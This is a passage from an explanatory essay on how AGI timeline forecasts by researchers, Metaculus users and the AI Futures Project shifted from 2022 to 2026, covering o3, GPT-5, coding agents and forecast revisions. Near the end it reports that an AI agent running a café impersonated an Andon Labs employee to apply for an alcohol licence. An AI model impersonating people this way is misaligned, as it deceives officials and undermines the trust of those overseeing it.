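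New members could also account for some of the change on Metaculus. They are a less likely explanation for the spring of 2022 than for the months after ChatGPT, because the general public had not yet taken up chatbots. Forecasters in April and May 2022 couldn't use PaLM or Gato, since neither was open to the public, but they could examine published test results, which were better evidence than a remark on Twitter.

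### Why Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. On Twitter that May, he estimated 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

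Hinton's main reason was a comparison of neural networks with brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, whereas he put the large language models of the time at a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4 seemed to contain hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. For much of his career, Hinton had assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain. He now suspected that the models' learning method, which works backwards from each error to adjust every connection, might already be better than whatever method the brain uses.

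He also argued that a company can run a thousand copies of a model, have each learn from different data, and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy benefits from what the others learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a physicist has to spend years explaining quantum mechanics to a student in words.

The first argument overlooks that GPT-4 had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so its greater knowledge doesn't show that it learned more from each page. Hinton replied to a version of this objection by pointing out that a trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples. But that compares a model with enormous prior training to a person who may have had little relevant practice. AlphaGo had a similar advantage over Lee Sedol, since it had played far more games.

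Both arguments explain why machines could surpass people, but neither implies a particular year. Hinton had known for decades that computers can copy a network exactly. His revision came from seeing how well the new models worked and then giving this fact more importance. He often mentioned PaLM's ability to explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of understanding.

Hinton's departure from Google made his judgement more persuasive to outsiders, because he no longer had an employer's product to promote and said that part of him regretted his life's work. But people who read about his revised timeline were still hearing it from an authority. A researcher who took part in the October survey could have shortened her timeline because of GPT-4, because of Hinton, or because Hinton had persuaded her to take GPT-4 seriously.

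### Trying the systems and hearing about them

Survey results suggest that researchers did not simply adopt the views they saw in the news. Much of the AI news in 2023 was about danger, including the open letters on AI safety and Hinton's warnings. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, 55% still thought that public concern about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, down slightly from 59% in 2022.

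Researchers who rejected the warnings could still have accepted the claims about speed, so this doesn't prove that they shortened their timelines because of what they saw for themselves. The warnings may also have taken effect slowly. Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 on a more direct question, about the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

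In 2023, 60% of surveyed researchers said that progress in the area they had worked in longest had been faster in the second half of their time there, up from 56% in 2022. That change is small compared with the one-third cut in the expected wait for HLMI. The difference suggests that many researchers were reacting to progress outside their own speciality, either because they had tried a chatbot or because they had heard about one.

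Surveys of the public have the same limitation. Anthis and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after ChatGPT's release and found that respondents expected sentient AI sooner in the second survey. But in June 2022, months before the release, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The claim became international news, although hardly anyone outside Google could talk to LaMDA. Respondents in 2023 might have been thinking of Lemoine's claim, their own conversations with ChatGPT, or both.

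Comparing users with non-users after the fact would not solve the problem. People who already expected AGI soon were probably quicker to try ChatGPT, so they would have had shorter timelines even if using it had not changed their views. News coverage also influenced how people used the systems. Someone who had read about the unicorn GPT-4 drew for Microsoft researchers might ask it for a drawing and be impressed, while a reader of stories about its arithmetic mistakes might ask for a sum and conclude that it was not very capable.

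Researchers also hear about survey results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says the first survey became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Some respondents in later rounds may have remembered its forecast dates and adjusted their answers towards or away from them.

A randomised experiment in the autumn of 2022 could have separated the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of hearing about it. Researchers could have recorded people's AGI timelines, given some early access to ChatGPT, shown others only articles about it, and asked everyone again a few weeks later. By the October 2023 survey, it was too late to find a comparable group of AI researchers who had neither tried a chatbot nor heard what other people thought of it.

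## From OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, December 2024 to late 2025

Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, many people who follow AI closely brought forward their predicted dates for AGI and then pushed them back, although AI systems kept improving at a fairly steady rate. OpenAI's o3 model prompted much of the early excitement. Eight months after o3, many commentators took the company's GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled.

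### o3's test score and Altman's blog post

o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI announced it on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a run of product announcements in December 2024. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, presented the results in person alongside Sam Altman, so viewers got the company's publicity and an outside group's measurement at the same event.

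Each task in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models' scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 unpublished tasks, o3 scored 75.7% when it made six attempts at each, and 87.5% when it made 1,024.

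ARC Prize later estimated that the cheaper run cost about $26 a task and the run with more attempts about $4,560, compared with roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice tasks. The test was already close to its limit, since a combination of inexpensive programs from a public competition could score 81% on another private set of tasks.

ARC Prize still called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". In the same post, it said that o3 was not AGI because it failed some very easy tasks. It also said that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95%.

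The public never got to use the model that earned these scores. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was a different model that used less computing power for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium on the original test, and under 3% on the new one. Unlike ChatGPT's first users, people curious about o3 had to rely on a test score for four months, and then could try only a weaker version.

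In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post looking back on OpenAI's first nine years, Altman (2025) wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date for AGI. His only prediction for 2025 was that the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" and change how much companies produce. He described superintelligence as a goal beyond AGI.

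TIME quoted the sentence about AGI from Altman's post and gave OpenAI's definition of the term. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined that sentence with his prediction about agents and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Its headline gave a date that is not in the post. The journalist had some excuse, because *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman had said in an interview in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025.

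Other company leaders gave early dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is usually more cautious, said AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years.

### A story set in 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, design better successors and soon far surpass people. Readers can choose between two endings, and separate appendices give the team's numerical forecasts.

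The story spread widely, partly because of its form. The AI Futures Project later said that publishing it as a website with diagrams and expandable notes had worked far better than expected. Kokotajlo also had a reputation for foresight. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recalls an essay in which he predicted the next few years of AI, and says that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history.

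The team expected events to take longer than in the story. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, another co-author suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

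AI 2027 is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when drafting began in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, but the story kept its date because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and changing a nearly finished story would have taken a lot of work.

In AGI forecasts, the most likely year, or mode, is often earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 50% over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027, but her median is the end of 2028. If a journalist quotes her mode in spring and her median in autumn, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back by a year or more, even though it hasn't changed.

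A story also has to include details that its authors think are improbable. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had given a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal its fictional AI develops, because exact goals are hard to predict. Readers could easily overlook this, since the title includes a year and a detailed plot makes events easier to imagine without making them more likely.

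In Menon and Zhang's experiment, a date from unnamed experts, given without reasons, did little to change Americans' expectations. *AI 2027* had named authors, gave reasons and told a story, so it may have been more persuasive. It reached a large audience, but that doesn't show whether readers changed their timelines.

### GPT-5 and the retreat from "AGI"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Goldman wrote that it "landed with a thud", offering incremental improvements and a system for routing questions between models when many people had expected a breakthrough. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, called GPT-5 impressive but said it was nowhere near AGI because it lacked real understanding and could not keep learning from experience.

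That summer Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years. By August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, both called AGI overhyped.

None of these statements gives a new date. An executive could expect the same machines in the same year but stop calling them AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, suspected this was happening. He told Goldman that companies found it smarter to discuss AGI privately with investors, because playing it down in public helped them avoid regulation.

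OpenAI also had commercial reasons both to use the term "AGI" and to avoid it. Talk of AGI had helped it raise billions of dollars, but under their agreement, Microsoft would get only restricted access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly trying to remove the clause. Executives' enthusiasm in January and their caution in August are therefore both weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

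### How far the forecasts moved

Recorded forecasts give a better picture of the change.

| Median forecast | Early 2025 | October–November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | July 2031 | October 2033 | November 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | 2035 | January 2035 |

The Metaculus date moved two years and four months later during 2025, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's account of the year for 80,000 Hours (2026). An October copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) already showed nearly all of this move. But two readings about ten months apart can't show how much of the move followed GPT-5's launch.

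About a year of the shift could simply reflect the passing of a year, as with the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019. The median forecast was six and a half years away in January 2025 and nearly eight years away a year later, so the expected wait grew, but by less than the date moved. New members may also explain part of the shift.

Any response to o3 in the Metaculus forecasts was small compared with the change in what company leaders were saying. In December 2024 forecasters already gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, and the median was still in 2031 at the start of 2025.

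Kokotajlo pushed his date back from 2027 to 2028 when excitement over reasoning models was at its height. He cited an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, and added that signs of slowing returns from bigger training runs had probably influenced his intuition. Lifland shortened his timeline from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December and 2031 in April, because of early results from the team's own model and higher scores than he expected on a test of AI research skills.

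### The December 2025 revision

On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model and explained it in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like the model published with the story, it starts from the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

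The forecasters extend this trend and guess how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. They then adjust the date for changes in computing power and staff, and for the help AI gives AI researchers along the way.

With typical settings, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027. This is an AI that writes software far faster than a company's best programmers. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

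| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other quantities, mostly growth in time horizons | 1 year |

The largest correction concerns diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI tools doubled the amount of research a company could do, its software would improve twice as fast for as long as research stayed at that level. The forecasters had overlooked that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the same effort produces less over time. They also found a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before full automation.

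Only about 0.6 years of the five-year change came from AI systems doing worse than expected on METR's measure of the tasks they complete 80% of the time. Even that figure leaves out a strong result by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate. The forecasters say improvements to their modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. They had mostly found mistakes in their earlier reasoning, and had not seen AI slow down sharply.

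Their personal forecasts moved less than the model because they had never fully trusted it. In April, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, about a year later than the model's, to allow for errors nobody had found. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition still put full automation of coding at most five years away, but that he was mostly following the model.

News reports made the change look larger and simpler than it was. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. They had also presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two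 and a half years.

The reasons for the revision also changed in the retelling. On a Japanese technology site, 一色 (2026) attributed it to power shortages, delays in building data centres and limited chip supplies. Slower growth in computing power does account for some of the delay, but less than the correction for AI's help with research. A reader could conclude that the industry had hit new physical obstacles, when the revision came mainly from changed assumptions about how research works.

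### Disappointment on a steady trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. 80,000 Hours reports that the best available score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that GPT-5 was in the middle of this faster trend. Wiblin added that a straight line might also fit the whole record, since there were few data points from earlier years. Progress had not slowed under either interpretation.

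The name "GPT-5" helps explain why the model disappointed so many people. GPT-4 had been a large improvement over GPT-3, so people expected another jump of that size. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, and users had already seen much of the improvement. GPT-5 would have seemed a modest step to someone comparing it with o3, released four months earlier, but a huge one to someone who had last used the original GPT-4. If OpenAI had given the name to its first reasoning model in 2024, people might have seen that release as the major advance and the 2025 model as a routine update.

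The year's results were also close to what forecasters had predicted. According to a study Wiblin describes, people with fairly short timelines made predictions at the start of 2025 that were, on average, about right on measures of AI capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. By the rule for updating on evidence, results that both groups expected equally should change neither group's timeline much. Moving to a longer timeline would then need some other justification, or would come from mood.

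Yet progress that stays on trend can be a good reason to expect AGI later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with AI perhaps completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. He judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than he had thought.

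Before o3, a hypothetical forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI's gains in mathematics and coding will soon carry over to everything else. If they do, she thinks AGI is 80% likely by 2029, and if they don't, 20%. Her overall forecast is 26%. o3's result makes her double the chance of a carry-over to 20%, which raises her forecast to 32%. By autumn the gains clearly haven't carried over, so she rules that out and lowers her forecast to 20%. She shortened her timeline and then lengthened it during a year of steady progress, and both changes were reasonable.

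Wiblin says one of the main technical reasons timelines grew longer was that reasoning models' skills did not spread as widely as hoped. Companies had trained these models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and people in the industry hoped the skill would carry over to work that is harder to check. Models trained to follow instructions had already learned to do so across almost every kind of request. But the reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code and still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline because it closed off one plausible route to very rapid progress.

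The Epoch index can't show whether this pessimism was right, because benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks, and a model can keep improving on those at the expected rate while still being poor at managing a project. Revenue is a rough measure of usefulness, and it suggests the pessimism was misplaced. The forecasters in the study Wiblin described expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. Customers were evidently finding uses for the models, even if many of those uses were tasks that AI already did best.

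His other technical reason was cost. Wiblin reported that more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from spending longer on each question. Companies could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to extend it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary use. Some agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer.

More training also looked expensive. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a problem, and the only feedback it gets is whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the economics of AI, estimated that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training on text.

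Wiblin had doubts about the cost argument even as he made it, because companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. The price of a given result was also falling fast. A year after o3's expensive ARC-AGI-1 result, OpenAI matched it for about $11 a task. In a February 2026 update, Wiblin added that Ord's estimate relied on limited data from early models and might be too pessimistic.

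By July Wiblin had withdrawn much of the argument. Researchers at Redwood had found that AI cost about 3% as much as people on METR's tasks, and that this percentage stayed about the same as the tasks grew longer. If an engineer charges $100 an hour, for example, the AI does a one-hour task for about $3 and a ten-hour task for about $30. Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark, and he was still unsure how far reasoning skills carry over to other work.

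The argument about cost was mistaken, but it could still have lengthened timelines, because people who believed it in 2025 had a reason to expect slower progress. But some of the worries that spread that autumn were not new. People had objected for years that AI couldn't keep learning on the job, and Wiblin says this objection drew more attention in the second half of 2025. He later judged that the swing from urgency in February to calm in October had probably gone too far. A combination of mood and technical news fits the evidence better than either alone. Specialists had good reasons to move their dates somewhat later, and GPT-5's reception made those reasons seem stronger than they were. Within weeks, new coding agents had begun to shift opinion back toward shorter timelines.

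## Coding agents and personal "AGI moments," winter 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, about two months after the mood about AGI had turned pessimistic, many programmers began giving whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used it through Claude Code, a program that lets the model read files, write and run code, and fix what fails. Some described the experience as a turning point for their profession. By April, two well-known forecasters had moved their dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. Yet one of the two Metaculus dates for general AI moved later over roughly the same period.

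### What changed in December

Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people found AI agents too unreliable to use. By the end of the year, programmers were posting games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Wiblin saw no progress on the weaknesses critics had named, such as the inability to keep learning on the job. His best explanation is that more data and computing power had made the models less likely to fail at each step of a long task. Eventually, handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it yourself.

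A small improvement in accuracy could feel large on long projects. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its projects, and one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time finishes 82%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but a programmer would notice that she no longer had to redo most of her projects.

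The companies had also made coding agents their top priority, partly because a computer can check whether code works. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours pointed out that if the new agents proved as good as people hoped, it would be because Anthropic had trained them on that kind of work, not because reasoning skills had generalized after all. If companies have to train models separately for each kind of work, success in programming is weaker evidence that models will succeed at jobs where answers are hard to check.

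### Why using an agent can persuade more than a test score

A benchmark measures how a model did on problems that someone else chose, and the reader has to trust that the problems are hard and that the model hasn't seen the answers. A programmer who gives an agent a bug in her own company's software knows roughly how long she would have needed to fix it, and that the solution isn't on the internet. If the agent fixes in twenty minutes what would have taken her a day, she learns something about her own work that she couldn't have learned from a published score.

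She has also seen very few tasks. METR reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. Wiblin describes METR's rule of thumb that, at that length, models complete about a third of tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never. A programmer whose work falls mostly in the first group will think that agents can replace her, and a colleague whose work falls in the last will think they are useless, though both would be describing the same model accurately.

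Wiblin notes that past results suggest people also tend to overestimate how much time they save, and checking has become harder. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. If a programmer supervises four agents for a day and they finish four tasks, each task took a day, even though she got through four days' work.

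### Andrej Karpathy's reversal

The best-known change of mind that winter was Andrej Karpathy's. Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said that making them work would take another decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him titled "Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away". Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." He compared the change to a magnitude-9 earthquake and the agents to a powerful alien tool.

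Karpathy's December remarks, as Wiblin quotes them, are about programming. They contain no date for AGI and do not withdraw his earlier estimate. The summary published with Wiblin's episode describes Karpathy as having completely reversed his view, which is fair if it refers to his view of agents. But someone who remembered the October interview by its title could easily conclude that he had also reversed his view of AGI.

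He could have kept the ten-year estimate without contradicting himself, because an agent that writes most of the code while an expert checks it is a long way from one that can do her whole job unsupervised for months. But if he had expected useful agents to take years, their arrival in two months was a good reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner, unless he thought the hardest problems were still untouched. His remarks are good evidence that an expert who had recently been dismissive of coding tools now thought they had improved sharply, but they don't include a new AGI forecast.

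Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, went further in January 2026 with an essay titled *2026: This is AGI*. It defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and counted agents that can work for long periods as AGI. A programmer could reasonably call her coding agent AGI under this definition, but not under the one in OpenAI's Charter or the one in Metaculus' harder question, which includes a model car task.

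Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it benefits when founders and other investors believe that agents are about to become a huge market. Its essay is therefore weak evidence about timelines, but a reader who adopts its definition of AGI would conclude that AGI has already arrived.

### What went into the April 2026 forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records Kokotajlo and Lifland's change of mind in much more detail. They forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

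Part of the change came from METR's measurements. The forecasters added results for the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast growth in time horizons since 2024. They also reanalysed the existing data and switched to a new version of METR's measure, which showed a faster trend than the old one. Together these changes shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

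Only results for new models are new evidence about what AI can do. A new version of a test can be more accurate than the old one, but switching to it can change a forecast even if no new model has come out, as rewording a survey question can.

Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of the time horizon that AI needs, at an 80% success rate, to replace a company's programmers. METR doesn't measure this requirement. In December his median was three years of skilled human work, and he lowered it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

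AI Futures Project doesn't quantify how much each reason contributed, but a simplified calculation gives a rough idea. If the horizon starts at one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant, reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.6 doublings and reaching a one-year horizon takes about 11.

| Doubling time | Wait if AI needs a three-year horizon | Wait if AI needs a one-year horizon |
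|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by 25 months. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower requirement accounts for the other 6 to 9. Kokotajlo's own date moved by only about a year and a half, because his model is more complicated and allows AI to speed up its own development. The example still suggests that the pace of progress mattered more than his lower requirement.

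Lifland's forecast supports the same conclusion. The update lists no change to his requirement, yet his median moved by about as many months as Kokotajlo's. This was a smaller proportional change because his date was further away. Measured from April 2026, Lifland's remaining wait fell by a little over a quarter, while the lower requirement and faster doubling together cut Kokotajlo's by more than a third.

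It may have been reasonable for Kokotajlo to lower the requirement after one model impressed him. The requirement is a guess about how well success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to a programmer's real job, so if a model is more useful at work than its measured horizon suggested, a shorter horizon may be enough. But Opus 4.6's test result had already influenced the doubling time, so the same model moved his date in two ways. Outsiders can check the effect on the doubling time against METR's data, but they can't check how impressed he should have been.

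Commenting on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader inferred that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed, and slightly sensitive to the opinions of people inside AI companies. Another commenter, apparently one of the forecasters, agreed and added that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be significantly better evidence than METR's time horizons.

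Another commenter expected full automation of AI research in early 2031 and placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After more thought, he decided he was close to Lifland on automated coding and expected expert-level AI later than he had first said. He remarked that his views were evidently not very stable on reflection. Differences of a few months between forecasts may therefore mean very little, even when the forecasters know the subject well.

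AI Futures Project also cited sales of Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in early February, nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respected still predicted very early dates for automated AI research, but the forecasters gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

Their medians for AGI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, to about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and about mid-2033 for Lifland. Both were still later than the 2028 and 2031 medians they had given a year before, when *AI 2027* came out, so the winter's enthusiasm had reversed only part of the previous year's shift toward later dates.

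### Wiblin's list

In July 2026 Wiblin went through the year's evidence item by item and estimated how each should change his own timeline.

| Evidence | Effect on Wiblin's date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Very useful agents arrived about a year before he expected | Earlier |
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted | Earlier |
| Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research | Earlier |
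| Anthropic's Mythos model came about three months ahead of the trend | Earlier |
| Giving models longer to think cost less than he had believed | Earlier |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months | None |
| AI remained poor at messy, real-world work | Later |

His date for AGI moved about one year earlier, which he thought was fairly typical of people who follow AI closely. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by full automation of AI research in 2027, but thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance that getting there would take until the mid-2030s.

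Wiblin didn't say how much weight he gave each item on his list, so readers can't check whether they add up to one year. Several items also overlap. Better coding agents raise revenue by attracting paying customers, and they speed up Anthropic's research by helping its staff. A forecaster who treated better agents, higher revenue and faster research as independent discoveries would count much of the same improvement three times.

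His discussion of Anthropic's research shows how much a result can depend on which cases a company reports. Anthropic found that Mythos suggested a better research direction than its staff had chosen in 64% of cases where the researchers already thought they had gone wrong, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI systems did the judging in both sets of cases.

The Mythos result also looked less dramatic on closer inspection. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model seemed to represent six months of progress in three. Progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, as Anthropic developed Mythos into a successor, even though the company's staff were using Mythos themselves. Wiblin thinks Mythos was probably ahead of schedule because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. If so, similar jumps will come whenever a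 company can afford to train another one, and progress will continue at the old rate in between.

Wiblin's main reason for caution comes from tests far from programming. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee while applying for an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

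New cafés often fail under human managers too, so the losses alone don't show that Mona was a bad manager. A simulated vending-machine business allows a clearer comparison. The best models ended with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin knows of no measure that shows whether models' business skills are catching up with their programming skills. If they aren't, an "AGI moment" with a coding agent is weak evidence about when AI will be able to run a business.

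### The forecasts that did not follow

Between November 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median dates for two AGI questions moved in opposite directions. The median for weakly general AI moved later, from November 2027 to August 2028, so it remained about two years away. The median for the first general AI system, the harder question, moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032.

That second move would be about a year instead of eight months if measured from other readings that winter, which put the median in October or November 2033. Because readings a few weeks apart differ this much, it would be unwise to attribute a particular number of months to Opus 4.5.

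The easier milestone moved later while the harder one moved earlier, possibly because the easier question requires things that coding agents do little to bring closer, such as mastering *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model might be able to pass all four tests long before anyone runs them on a single system. The harder question includes a programming test, and forecasters may also have expected automated coding to speed up the rest of AI research.

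Specialists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on other questions) put it in 2047. The survey required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could replace most programmers would still fall far short.

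Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80% likely. For example, an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, gives it about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall median is some years later, so her 2050 date is not directly comparable with Metaculus' 2032.

Revenue has become a common argument against forecasts this late. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argued that growth in sales and in METR's time horizons had shifted the burden of proof to sceptics, who used to call short timelines speculative but now have to explain why such strong trends would stop. He also doubts that people who use AI every day are mistaken about its value.

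Bouchard replied to Schubert that narrow AI could make a great deal of money without leading to AGI. She also objected to extending a trend without explaining what drives it, since by that reasoning an accelerating car would eventually exceed the speed of light. This is a strong objection to using revenue to predict when AGI will arrive. Revenue still refutes the claim that AI is useless, and it makes AGI somewhat more likely to come soon because it pays for more chips and research.

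Some economists doubt the effects of advanced AI as much as its arrival. Schubert describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked economists to assume that AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They expected the economy to be growing only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 61% today. Someone with that view could accept everything programmers said about Claude Code and still not expect society to change much.

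### Whose experience people hear about

Programmers were the first to use agents that could do a large part of their job, and many of them spend a lot of time online. Suppose 1,000 programmers try a new agent and 300 are amazed. If one in ten of the amazed programmers posts about it, and one in a hundred of the other 700, readers see 30 enthusiastic posts and 7 unenthusiastic ones. About 80% of the posts are enthusiastic, although only 30% of the programmers were amazed.

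The figures are invented, but the imbalance is likely. Well-known critics do publish their doubts, but an event organiser who gives up after an agent botches a venue booking has little reason to tell anyone. Many people who publish AGI forecasts write code or work with people who do, so their experience may make AI's progress in other jobs look faster than it is.

Spending is a partial check on the enthusiasm in online posts, because it includes customers who never post. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, and Wiblin reports that the price of renting an AI chip introduced in 2022 had risen by half since agents took off in December. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent. These figures suggest that the enthusiasm is more than talk, though it's unclear from them how much of the demand comes from programming.

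Studies inside AI companies could provide better evidence, and in November 2026 one of them changed forecasts more than the personal accounts had. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors.

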